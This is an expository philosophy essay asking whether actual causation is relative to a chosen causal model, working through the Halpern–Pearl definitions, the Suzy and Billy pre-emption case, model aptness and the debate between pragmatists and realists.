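# Is Actual Causation Relative to a Model or an Objective Feature of the World?

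## Actual causation and causal models

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. Philosophers also call it token or singular causation, to distinguish it from the general causation in a statement like "smoking causes lung cancer". An example is the claim that the ice on the road, and not the driver's phone, caused this crash. People mostly make such claims after the fact, as Hitchcock notes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021). Judgments of moral responsibility and legal liability draw on them.

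The most popular definitions of actual causation now use causal models, which are sets of variables joined by equations. Such a definition gives a verdict only relative to a model, and two models of the same episode can give different verdicts even when neither contains a falsehood. This raises the question of whether any facts about what caused what are independent of the choice of model. Pragmatists, as the term is used here, hold that the modeller's purposes help to fix causal verdicts. Realists hold that causal facts do not depend on anyone's interests, norms or ways of describing things. A middle view holds that causation is relative to something mind-independent.

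### The rock throwers and the but-for test

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and an instant later Billy's flies through the empty space where it stood. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) attributes the example to the philosopher Ned Hall, and it appears in nearly every paper on the subject.

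The obvious test for actual causation is whether the effect would have happened but for the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace this but-for test back to David Hume in 1748 and describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. It usually works. If Suzy had been alone with the bottle, it would have survived but for her throw, so the test would count her throw as a cause. The test fails when Billy also throws. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's rock would have shattered it just as it did. By the but-for test, then, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter.

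Philosophers call this structure pre-emption, where one event brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have brought about. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory made counterfactuals ("if this had not happened, that would not have happened") central to the study of causation, recognised the problem and tried to solve it with chains. On his theory, one event causes another when a series of events connects them and each event would not have happened without the one before. This handles an easier version of the story, in which Billy doesn't throw because he sees Suzy throw. Once her rock is in the air, Billy is no longer going to throw, so the shattering depends on the flying rock, and the flying rock depends on her throw. In the harder version, both rocks are in the air. If Suzy's had vanished halfway, Billy's would still have caused the shattering, so the shattering doesn't depend on her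 flying rock and the chain is broken at its last step.

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later. If a later shattering is a different event, then the actual shattering does depend on her throw. Lewis did not accept this as a general policy, because it counts too many things as causes. For example, a poison might kill more slowly when the victim has eaten. If any change in the timing of a death makes it a different death, then the victim's dinner was one of the causes of the death.

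### Variables, equations and interventions

The newer approach keeps the but-for idea but applies it within a causal model. A modeller first chooses variables. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, BT the same for Billy, and BS 1 if the bottle shatters and 0 if it does not. The modeller takes some values as given, here that both children throw, and structural equations determine the rest. The equation for the bottle might be BS = max(ST, BT), which makes BS equal to 1 whenever at least one child throws.

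Halpern and Hitchcock compare a structural equation to an assignment statement in a programming language, because the values on the right determine the value on the left and not the reverse. In their example, low air pressure brings a barometer's reading down, but nobody can lower the air pressure by pushing the needle. A structural equation captures this difference, which an ordinary algebraic equation between pressure and reading would lose.

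An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside while leaving the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, the modeller replaces whatever determined ST with ST = 0 and solves the equations again. Only variables that depend on ST, directly or through others, can change as a result. Hitchcock likens this to Lewis's idea that a small miracle makes the "if" clause true. If Suzy's rock had missed, she would still have thrown it, because intervening on the hit does not change the throw.

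Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the facts determine which equations are correct. For example, a model of a forest fire might have variables for the fire (F), a lightning strike (L) and a dropped match (D). If either the lightning or the match is enough to burn the forest, the correct equation is F = max(L, D), and if the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, D). An experiment could in principle show which equation is correct, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat the equations as objective, though they think the choice of variables is partly subjective.

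An equation like F = max(L, D) covers every combination of circumstances, so it leaves open whether lightning struck, whether anyone dropped a match, and whether there was a fire. A claim of actual causation, by contrast, picks out one event as the cause of another, given what actually happened. Defining actual causation in terms of causal models is therefore not circular, even though the models contain causal information of their own. Hitchcock describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic skeleton of causal structure. A person could know the whole skeleton and predict the result of every intervention, but still have no rule for picking out the actual causes.

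In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald uses "recipe" for a rule that derives claims of actual causation from a given causal model. Under the but-for test, a very simple recipe, X = x caused Y = y in a model if both values are actual and some intervention changing X would change Y. People who disagree about whether the model's equations represent counterfactuals or general causal relations can still argue productively about the recipe. McDonald counts this among the more interesting contributions of causal models to the debate.

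### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The best-known definition of actual causation in terms of causal models comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call it perhaps the most prominent definition in current use, and the most influential judging by citations. It has three versions: the 2001 original, a 2005 update, and the modified definition that Halpern (2015) set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

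Some notation first. M stands for the variables and their equations, and u for the background conditions taken as given, which settle such things as whether Suzy throws. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ comes out true when one solves the equations of M under u. Square brackets mark interventions, so "(M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ" means that φ would be true if an intervention set Y to y. X may be a single variable or several taken together. Under the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) when three conditions hold:

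- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2. There is a set W of variables, none of them in X, with actual values w, and there is an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. Without AC3, if dropping a lit match caused the fire, then dropping a lit match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

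AC2, the substantive condition, is the but-for test with one change. When asking what would have happened without the cause, one may hold other variables fixed at their actual values. If W, the set of variables held fixed, is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test, so anything that passes that test still counts as a cause.

The earlier versions were more permissive about the values of W and so needed more restrictions. In 2001 Halpern and Pearl let W take any values, including values that never occurred. They added a sufficiency clause requiring that φ still hold when X has its actual value and W has its new values, even if any selection of the remaining variables is also returned to its actual values. An example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows why this clause is too weak. A prisoner can die in two ways: B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or C fires a gun that he has loaded himself.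 In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Intuitively, A's loading did not cause the death, since B never fired the gun. But if B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on what A did, so the 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause. The 2005 version avoids this result by requiring that φ also hold when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If C does not shoot and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. The problem hardly arises under the modified definition, which holds W at its actual values, because C did shoot, and with C shooting the prisoner dies whatever A does.

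Freezing variables at their actual values gives the answers people want, but Halpern and Pass admit that it can look ad hoc. They defend it with a different kind of case. Suppose a person's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through a prejudice about who repays. Someone who thinks it legitimate to consider salary but not the prejudice will want to isolate the effect that runs through salary, and can do so by freezing the lender's perception of reliability at its actual value and varying gender. Freezing is therefore a general way to follow an influence along one path at a time. This shows that freezing is useful, but not that it identifies actual causation, and Halpern does not claim that it does. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

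The modified version is the simplest of the three to state, and from here on "the Halpern–Pearl definition", without further qualification, means that version.

### One episode, two models

The model already introduced has three variables, ST, BT and BS, with the equation BS = max(ST, BT), and both children throw. If Suzy does not throw, Billy still does, so the bottle shatters. Holding BT at its actual value of 1 does not change this, because BT = 1 is enough to make BS = 1. Suzy's throw alone therefore fails the definition's condition AC2, and Billy's fails for the same reason. Setting both ST and BT to 0 leaves the bottle intact, so the only cause of the shattering in this model is the pair ST = 1 and BT = 1. Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause".

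The two earlier versions give a different answer. They let us suppose that Billy does not throw, although he did. Under that supposition, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she does not, so Suzy's throw is a cause on its own. Billy's throw is also a cause on its own, by the same argument. This fits Halpern's proof that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones.

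None of the versions singles out Suzy, and no other recipe could, because the two throws play the same role in the equation and any recipe that makes one a cause must also make the other a cause. Hitchcock points out that the same model would fit a different episode, in which both rocks strike the bottle at the same instant. People want a symmetric verdict for that episode, though they disagree somewhat about which one. Most say that each throw caused the shattering. Freezing variables at their actual values doesn't give this verdict, which McDonald accordingly treats as a shortcoming. Halpern sees merit in both this verdict and the alternative, that only the pair of throws is a cause, since the alternative at least distinguishes cases where either event would have been enough from cases where the effect needed both.

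The problem with the three-variable model of the original story is that it leaves out the fact that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Hitchcock still calls the model minimally adequate, because it gets the actual events right and every counterfactual that follows from it is true.

Halpern and Pearl add that fact with two more variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become:

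- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

In the middle equation, Billy's rock hits an intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already struck. Solving the equations for what happened, and then for three interventions, gives the following values.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
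| Suzy does not throw, BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The plain but-for test still fails for Suzy's throw, as the second row shows, because Billy's rock would shatter the bottle if she did not throw. But BH was in fact 0, and the definition allows us to hold it at that value. With BH held at 0, the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw. AC2 therefore holds with W = {BH}, AC1 and AC3 are immediate, and Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Halpern and Pass describe her throw as a but-for cause conditional on BH = 0.

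The same argument does not work for Billy, because it would require freezing SH at 0, and its actual value is 1. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters, whichever variables we freeze at their actual values. Billy's throw is also no longer part of a larger cause, as it was in the smaller model. The pair of throws now fails AC3 because Suzy's throw satisfies the other conditions without Billy's. The 2001 and 2005 versions give the same results for both children, though the argument is longer. For Billy's throw to count as a cause under those versions, we would have to suppose that Suzy does not throw. The sufficiency clause then requires the bottle to shatter even with BH set back to its actual value of 0, but the bottle does not shatter in that case.

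The frozen scenario is peculiar because Suzy never throws and Billy throws with perfect aim at a bottle in plain view, yet his rock doesn't hit it. Nobody believes this would have happened. The intervention on BH overrides the equation that would otherwise have made his rock hit, and Hitchcock notes that Hall has criticised the analysis. Still, the result matches ordinary judgment, and it relies on the fact people mention when asked why they blame Suzy, namely whose rock hit the bottle.

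Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that, in general, a model of pre-emption must contain a variable whose value differs depending on which event was the cause if it is to show that one event and not another was the cause. They compare such a variable, like BH in the bottle example, to evidence in court. To prove that A's bullet killed the victim and B's did not, the prosecution may show that the bullet entered from the left, where A was standing, and not from the right.

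The moral is sound advice for anyone who already thinks only one child's throw was the cause, but it doesn't explain why Billy's throw is part of the cause in one model and not in the other. Both models are of the same events, in which both children threw and Suzy's rock hit, and both sets of equations correctly describe what interventions on their own variables would do. Halpern prefers the larger model because he thinks a model should take into account why we think Suzy was the cause. That is a sensible rule for building models, but it means we choose the model partly because of our judgment about Suzy, and then derive the same judgment from the model. Someone who wants the larger model to reveal an independent fact about causation needs another reason for preferring it.

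Verdicts of this kind are model-relative, meaning they are true or false only given a particular causal model. McDonald observes in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that this holds for any recipe, not just Halpern and Pearl's. Getting from "Suzy's throw is a cause in this model" to "Suzy's throw caused the shattering" requires an account of which models are apt, that is, suitable for deciding what caused what in the situation. Philosophers have written far more about recipes than about aptness.

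### Two meanings of "objective"

People troubled by model-relativity usually say that it threatens the objectivity of causation. McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, begins from the common assumption that it is a "mind-independent, objective, matter of fact" whether a gun's firing caused a death or carbon emissions caused global warming. He complains that causal modelling, among other recent theories, has undermined this assumption by making causal facts relative "to models or to interests". Both phrases conflate different things, because relativity to models is not the same as relativity to interests, and "objective" has at least two meanings.

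Following the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, McDonald separates two senses of "objective". A matter can be mind-independent, meaning that it does not depend on anyone's interests, norms or ways of describing things. It can also be determinate, meaning that questions about it have a single correct answer, with nothing further to specify. McDonald uses "realism" for mind-independence and "objective" only for determinacy.

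Being relative and depending on what people think or decide are separate features, and a subject can have either without the other. Whether a train passenger is moving has no single answer until someone specifies a frame of reference, such as the platform or the carriage, but her speed relative to the platform is not a matter of opinion. In chess, a given move is either legal or not without further specification, but its legality depends on rules that people invented and could change.

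A theory of actual causation can accept mind-independence and reject determinacy. It might hold, for example, that Billy's throw is a cause relative to one way of fixing what could have happened but not relative to another, and that both of these are facts about the world. Another theory could accept determinacy and reject mind-independence by holding that a community's shared norms always single out one model as the right one. The question of whether Billy's throw is a cause would then have exactly one answer, but that answer would have been different if the norms had been different.

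The fact that people choose their models is therefore not enough to refute realism. People also choose frames of reference, and velocities relative to a frame are still real. Two questions matter. Once a model is chosen, does anything about the world make the causal verdict right or wrong? And does the verdict mean anything without a chosen model? McDonald thinks the answer to the second question is no, but that this is compatible with realism. If she had to give up one of the two kinds of objectivity, she would give up determinacy, because specifying what the causal claim is relative to restores it.

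## The pragmatist view that verdicts depend on a chosen model

The two models of Suzy and Billy give different answers about whether Billy's throw was part of the cause, and neither contains an error. Pragmatists see nothing wrong with this. In *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that introduced the 2005 version of their definition, Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give opposite answers about the same pair of events, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug".

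Halpern and Pearl define causation relative to a model because of how people argue about causes. When two lawyers disagree about what caused an injury, they usually disagree about which events matter and which to leave in the background, rather than about the meaning of "cause". Under a definition that applies only to a given model, they would have to argue about which model to choose, and Halpern and Pearl think that is what they should argue about. Most philosophers, they say, have instead assumed that there is one correct answer to whether A caused B.

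In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a fielder catches a ball that was heading towards a solid wall with a window behind it. Lewis felt pulled both ways about whether the catch kept the window from breaking. The ball never reached the wall, so the fielder must have saved the window, but the window was safe whatever the fielder did. Halpern and Pearl give each answer its own model. One model has variables for the catch, the presence of the wall and whether the ball hits the wall. In that model the catch is a cause of the window's safety and the wall is not, by the same argument as for Suzy and Billy. The other model includes the assumption that the wall stops any ball that reaches it. The window then stays whole whatever the fielder does, so the catch is not a cause. Both models are consistent with the physical facts. For a pragmatist, Lewis's two thoughts answer different questions, and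 there is no further question about what really saved the window.

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that verdicts of actual causation are partly subjective because the choice of variables is partly subjective, even though the world fixes the equations. They contrast this view with that of philosophers, who usually try to analyse causation much as a chemist analyses a molecule. They suspect that philosophers do so partly because they overlook that actual causation is only a small part of causation.

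Hitchcock later compared actual causation with justice. Since Socrates, philosophers have proposed definitions of justice and refuted them with counterexamples, and the same has happened with definitions of actual causation. The failure is easier to accept for justice, because people suspect that justice has many facets and is partly subjective. Hitchcock thinks we can say that actual causation also has many facets and is partly subjective, without denying that the world has an objective causal structure.

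### The traffic accident

Halpern and Hitchcock's main illustration is a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might say the cause was the road's bad design. An educator might name the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup with his girlfriend. Halpern and Hitchcock find all four answers reasonable and point out that a suitable choice of variables will accommodate each.

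But the four experts may not disagree. Suppose the crash would not have happened if any one of the four conditions had been missing. In a model with a variable for each, every condition passes the but-for test, so all four are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition. The engineer's model might have a variable for the road and none for the breakup. There is no verdict on the breakup in that model, which is different from a verdict that the breakup was not a cause. A realist can therefore accept all four answers and say that the crash had at least four causes and each expert mentioned the one that interested them.

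McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have conflated a pre-selective notion of causation, which ignores what people find relevant or salient, with a selective notion, which takes it into account, as ordinary causal talk clearly does. The traffic accident is good evidence that the selective notion depends on people's interests, but a realist about the pre-selective notion can agree with that. The fielder's catch is better evidence for pragmatism, because both models have a variable for the catch, but the catch is a cause in only one of them.

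### What makes a model a bad one

Halpern and Hitchcock address the worry that modellers who choose their own variables can thereby choose their verdicts. They imagine a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer must be able to justify the model behind this claim, and the opposing lawyer must know what counts as a legitimate objection to it. Halpern and Hitchcock propose that a critic should show that the chosen variables lead to equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about what people would observe or what interventions would do.

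A model can be criticised for the range of values it allows a variable to take. A sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. The soldiers obey any superior officer, but if orders conflict they obey the higher-ranking one. A modeller might give each officer a variable that is 1 for the order to march and 0 for no order. The officers' orders can't conflict in this model, so no equation can express the rule that the major's order prevails. Each variable needs a third value, for a different order.

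The right range also depends on what else is in the model. If a stuck front door opens only when the homeowner gives it a solid push, a model of the door needs just two values for the push, solid or not. If any push would set off the burglar alarm, a model of the door and the alarm needs three: no push, a normal push and a solid push.

Different variables must not stand for logically related events. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she would not have said it loudly, but her saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. Lewis excluded such pairs by adding a constraint to his theory. Modellers have a clear reason to exclude them, because they must be able to intervene on each variable separately, and nobody can make Martha say "hello" loudly without making her say "hello".

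The values of a single variable, on the other hand, must exclude one another. Suppose someone replaces SH and BH in the model of Suzy and Billy with one variable, H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. In this model one rock or the other always hits, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, whatever else we hold fixed. Suzy's lawyer might like this model, but the other side could rightly object that both rocks could have hit the bottle, or neither, and H cannot represent either possibility.

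A model can also fail because of how its variables handle timing. A careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and the forest will burn. If the model has a single variable for whether the forest burns at some time, one equation makes him go exactly when there is no fire, the other makes the fire happen exactly when he goes, and the two have no solution. A variable with three values (no fire, a fire in May, a fire in June) gives equations that have a solution, but they imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of June. Using two variables, one for a fire in each month, avoids both problems.

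Halpern and Hitchcock think that this kind of criticism can replace some old disputes in metaphysics, such as whether a forest fire delayed by heavy rain is the same fire or a different one. They doubt that anyone can make progress on this by thinking about the nature of events, whereas a modeller can say exactly how a bad choice of variables would mislead. They treat the question of whether a person's birth is a cause of their death similarly. When Jones dies just before his 80th birthday, people want to know what made the difference between his dying and his surviving. A variable with those two values has no value for the case in which Jones was never born, so anyone who uses it cannot conclude that his birth caused his death.

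Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect their guidelines to single out one set of variables. They say that a lawyer could object to a model if adding variables kept reversing the verdict, and that modellers who rank possibilities by normality must also defend their ranking.

Halpern and Pearl work through a case in which several models remain. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who charges. In the simplest model, the corporal follows the major if the major gives an order and otherwise follows the sergeant. The 2005 definition counts both orders as causes, because the charge would depend on the sergeant's order if the major were silent. Another model adds a variable for the sergeant's effective order, which any order from the major cancels, and in that model only the major's order is a cause. Halpern and Pearl also imagine a corporal who first checks whether the officers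 disagree and, if they do not, pays attention only to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's dialect is clearer. It would then make sense, they say, to call the sergeant the cause. (If the major still prevails in a disagreement, the major's order remains a but-for cause as well.)

Halpern and Pearl deny that this shows an "undisciplined freedom to tinker" with a model until it gives the desired answer. They think the original story is ambiguous and each model is a legitimate interpretation of it.

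This is a good reply to the charge that anything goes, but it also helps the realist. The two models give different verdicts because the story doesn't specify whether the corporal ignores the sergeant whenever the major speaks or listens to the sergeant whenever the officers agree. Someone who knew enough about the corporal could choose between the models without considering anyone's purposes.

The story of Suzy and Billy leaves out nothing of this kind, and the three-variable model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on its variables. The model omits whose rock hit the bottle, but every model omits something, and this omission matters only to someone who wants to know whose rock it was. The case for pragmatism is strongest here because the critic has no false prediction to point to.

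### What the concept is for

Another defence of pragmatism starts from the question of why people have a concept of actual causation. A causal model already predicts the result of every intervention on its variables, so it is unclear what people gain by also knowing the actual causes. The philosopher James Woodward approaches such questions by treating causal thinking as an "epistemic technology", to be judged by how well it serves our goals.

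Hitchcock's *Actual Causation: What's the Use?* (2017) argues that knowledge of actual causes is useful for planning because it helps people identify path-specific effects, meaning the influence that one event has on another along a particular route. In the easier version of the rock story, Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Stopping only Suzy will not save the bottle, because Billy will then throw. Someone who knows that there is an active route from Suzy's throw to the shattering can work out that stopping both of them will save it. The abstract of a talk at the Collège de France (2013) adds that knowledge of causal paths is crucial for plans with several steps but unnecessary for one-shot decisions.

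The single word "cause" may cover several tools. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, asks what someone would have to do about a cause in order to prevent its effect, and distinguishes three situations:

- A trainee assassin shoots a victim. Stopping the trainee is enough to save the victim, so Fischer calls the trainee's shot a total actual cause. It passes the but-for test.
- A supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee does not. Anyone who stops the trainee must now deal with the supervisor as well. The trainee's shot is a path-changing actual cause, which passes the but-for test when we hold other variables at their actual values.
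- The trainee and the supervisor shoot at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Both are threats from the start, and each shot is a contributing actual cause. This concept is close to the older Halpern–Pearl definitions.

These distinctions can matter in practice. Suppose a fuse blows every time someone turns on a toaster. The blown fuse is why there is no toast, but it is only a path-changing cause, because if the fuse had not blown, a short circuit might have started a fire. Someone who treats the blown fuse as a total cause and bypasses it could burn down the kitchen.

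Fischer concludes that there is no single concept of actual causation. In the third situation, the trainee's shot is an actual cause in one sense and not in another. Even within the same model, the verdict can depend on which of the three concepts is used. This adds to the relativity that comes from the choice of variables.

The appeal to planning works less well for the original story, in which both rocks are in the air. Anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both rocks, whichever would arrive first, so a concept designed for prevention might treat Suzy and Billy alike. Someone who wants to know whom to blame, or whose parents should pay for the bottle, may care a great deal about which rock hit, so a concept designed for blame might distinguish between them. The usual verdict does distinguish between them, so it seems to need support from some function other than prevention.

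### Actual causes as a way of learning a model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that claims of actual causation help people communicate and learn causal models, a function other than prevention or blame. Many definitions in effect test whether the bottle's shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw if we ignored Billy as a backup. Beckers complains that philosophers have argued at length about how to ignore the backup but have hardly asked why we should ignore it.

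He starts with the graph of a model, in which an arrow runs to each variable from every variable in its equation. If Y depends on X in any situation, a chain of arrows must lead from X to Y. So a learner can infer something about the model's structure from a single claim that Y might have been different if X had been different.

A learner who has tried every possible experiment at least once and adopted the simplest model that fits the results still cannot be sure that she has seen every possible outcome. The bottle might occasionally survive under conditions in which it has always shattered so far. If she is cautious, she also considers models with fewer connections between the variables, which allow more outcomes, but she finds a model less plausible the more connections it lacks.

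Beckers calls these other models structural simplifications. To make one, the learner deletes an arrow, say from Z to Y. The new equation for Y allows every value that Y could have had for some value of Z, given the values of the other variables in the equation. For instance, if Y = max(X, Z) and the learner deletes the arrow from Z, then Y is still 1 when X is 1, but Y may be either 0 or 1 when X is 0. An equation that allows more than one value makes the model nondeterministic.

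The arrow from Z to Y can be deleted only if no indirect route from Z to Y remains, since otherwise the learner gives up information without making the structure simpler in the relevant sense. The actual values of the variables left in Y's equation must also be enough to determine the actual value of Y. On Beckers's definition, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both actually hold and, in the original model or some structural simplification of it, Y might have had another value if X had been different.

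In the five-variable model of Suzy and Billy, the learner may delete the arrow from BH (Billy's rock hits) to BS (the bottle shatters), because Suzy's hit is enough to settle that the bottle shatters. The new equation would allow the bottle either to shatter or to survive if Suzy's rock had not hit. The bottle might therefore have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is an actual cause. The learner cannot delete the arrow from SH (Suzy's rock hits) to BS, because an indirect route through BH would remain and because Billy's failure to hit the bottle does not settle that it shatters. Billy's throw is not a cause in the original model, since Suzy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Nor is it a cause after any allowed deletion, since every such deletion breaks the only route from his throw to the bottle.

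Beckers takes this to show that actual causation is counterfactual dependence, given a very broad view of what is possible. He also reaches the usual verdict on Suzy and Billy without building it into the definition, which answers the complaint that freezing variables is ad hoc. He still tests the definition against familiar examples, since he accepts that it must give defensible verdicts to count as a definition of actual causation.

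But the learner must start with a list of variables, and Beckers assumes a true model for that list. If the list contains only ST, BT and BS, the true equation is BS = max(ST, BT). Deleting the arrow from BT makes Suzy's throw a cause, and deleting the arrow from ST makes Billy's throw a cause. So on this definition too, Billy's throw is a cause in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Beckers explains why a learner would want to know the actual causes in a model, but not why she should prefer one list of variables to another.

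### Agents instead of models

The agency theory also ties causation to people, but not through their choice of variables. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price propose that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compare causation with colour. On one common account, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so any explanation of what redness is must mention observers. Menzies and Price think that any explanation of what causation is must likewise mention agents.

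One objection is that the theory is circular, because "bringing about" is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price reply that people know what it is to bring something about from their own experience of acting, and need no prior concept of causation to recognise it. Another objection is that earthquakes have causes, although nobody can bring those causes about. They answer that such cases resemble, in the relevant respects, situations that people can manipulate.

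Price later defended a view he calls causal perspectivalism. He traces the difference between causes and effects to the fact that people deliberate about what to do in the future and treat the past as settled. Creatures who deliberated in the opposite direction in time would regard what we call effects as causes.

Price's view is more radical than Halpern and Hitchcock's in one way, because they treat the direction of influence between two variables as objective. But it gives modellers no extra freedom, because all human agents share the standpoint from which they deliberate, and a lawyer cannot adopt a different one to win a case. The agency theory also does not determine whether to use three variables or five for Suzy and Billy, since the same agent could use either model. An argument against one of these views may therefore not apply to the other.

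### Whether usefulness implies dependence on us

People classify mushrooms as poisonous because they want to avoid being poisoned. If nobody had cared about being poisoned, there might have been no word for poisonous mushrooms, but the mushrooms would have been just as deadly. The function of a concept can explain why people have it without making the facts it describes depend on people.

In the functional accounts of causation, too, people's purposes explain why they ask a question but do not determine its answer. Whether stopping the trainee assassin would be enough to save the victim does not depend on whether anyone wants to save the victim. Once Beckers's learner has a list of variables and the equations, it is a mathematical question whether some structural simplification makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

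The success of a definition does not show what causation is either. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have a model-relative theory that gives plausible verdicts in many difficult cases. In their theory, one starts by leaving open whether the cause and the effect occur, and then asks whether adding the cause guarantees the effect. They suggest that perhaps we should think of causes this way rather than in terms of what would have happened without them. *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) proves that a partly counterfactual definition gives the same verdicts, so the verdicts cannot favour one way of thinking over the other. Ackermans counts ease of use as a point in favour of counterfactuals, since it is hard to imagine events that neither occur nor fail to occur. But the usefulness of a way of thinking does not settle what causes are, and Ackermans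 adds that how we should think of causes also depends in part on what they are.

A pragmatist can reply that the comparison with mushrooms is unfair, because a mushroom is poisonous or not before anyone chooses a model. If Billy's throw is part of the cause only relative to a choice of variables, and only our purposes can guide that choice, then our purposes seem to matter more to claims about causes than to claims about poison.

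The guidelines for choosing variables weaken this reply, because facts about interventions rule out many models whatever anyone's purposes are. Purposes are needed only to choose among the remaining models. There, they might settle which claim a speaker is making, just as a speaker's intentions settle which Billy she means. Or they might help make the claim true, so that the same claim would have been false if people had wanted something else. Only the second would make causation depend on us, and neither the examples nor the functional accounts show that purposes do this. But realists still need a reason, independent of our interest in whose rock hit the bottle, to prefer the five-variable model.

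## The realist reply that one apt model is enough

Realists can treat causal models like divisors. Whether 12 divides evenly depends on the divisor, since it divides evenly by 3 but not by 5. But 12 is a composite number regardless of which divisor we consider, because at least one smaller number above 1 divides it evenly. Similarly, "Billy's throw is a cause" may be true in one model and false in another, but "Billy's throw is a cause in at least one apt model" is either true or false regardless of which model we consider.

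Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, proposed a definition of this kind. He calls a chain of variables a route when each one appears in the equation for the next. A route from cause to effect is active if some intervention on the cause would change the effect while variables on any other routes between them are held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed in this way is much like the freezing in the Halpern–Pearl definition. On Hitchcock's definition, one event causes another if and only if there is an active route between their variables in at least one appropriate causal model. But he requires only that such a model exist, so his definition yields a claim about two events that mentions no particular model.

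McDonald notes that many later authors, including Woodward, also require only one apt model. Ned Hall instead required in 2007 that the verdict hold in every apt model.

### Some apt models or all of them

If the three-variable and five-variable models of Suzy and Billy are the only apt models, then what caused the bottle to shatter depends on which recipe is used and on whether a cause must satisfy it in some apt model or in all of them.

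| Recipe | A cause in some apt model | A cause in all apt models |
|---|---|---|
| Older Halpern–Pearl definitions | Suzy's throw and Billy's throw | Suzy's throw only |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Suzy's throw, and also the pair of throws | Nothing |

Using "all" with the older definitions gives the ordinary verdict only because the table leaves out an even smaller model. That model has variables for Suzy's throw and the shattering, and leaves Billy's throw in the background. Billy throws anyway, so the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, and her throw is not a cause in the model. The model implies nothing false, and if it is apt too, Hall's requirement implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the shattering.

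If one apt model is enough, it is easy to establish that something is a cause, because a single apt model shows it, but hard to establish that something is not a cause, because one has to show that no apt model makes it one. If all apt models must agree, positive claims are harder to establish, and a single apt model can refute them. An account of aptness must therefore exclude models that wrongly imply causation if one model is enough, and models that wrongly imply its absence if all must agree. For this reason, McDonald thinks the choice between "some" and "all" matters less than it seems. She even treats authors who defend a single model, such as Halpern and Pearl, as using "all" with a standard so strict that only one model, or one group of equivalent models, is apt.

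Whether the definition requires causation in some apt model or in every apt model, conflicting results from different models are no longer a problem in themselves, because the definition already allows for them. The realist must now say which models are apt without mentioning anyone's interests.

### Strevens's objection to Woodward

A dispute between Woodward and the philosopher Michael Strevens shows how much depends on aptness. The dispute was about causal relations between variables, such as drinking bottled water and heart disease, rather than actual causation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defined a contributing cause relative to a set of variables. Roughly, X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y with the variables off the chain held fixed at some values. Strevens objected in 2007 that this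 makes causation depend on one's perspective, since someone has to choose the set.

According to McCain's *Interventionism Defended* (2015), Woodward replied in 2008 that his definition stated only when a set of variables correctly represents X as a contributing cause. He added that X is a contributing cause without qualification if at least one set correctly represents it as one.

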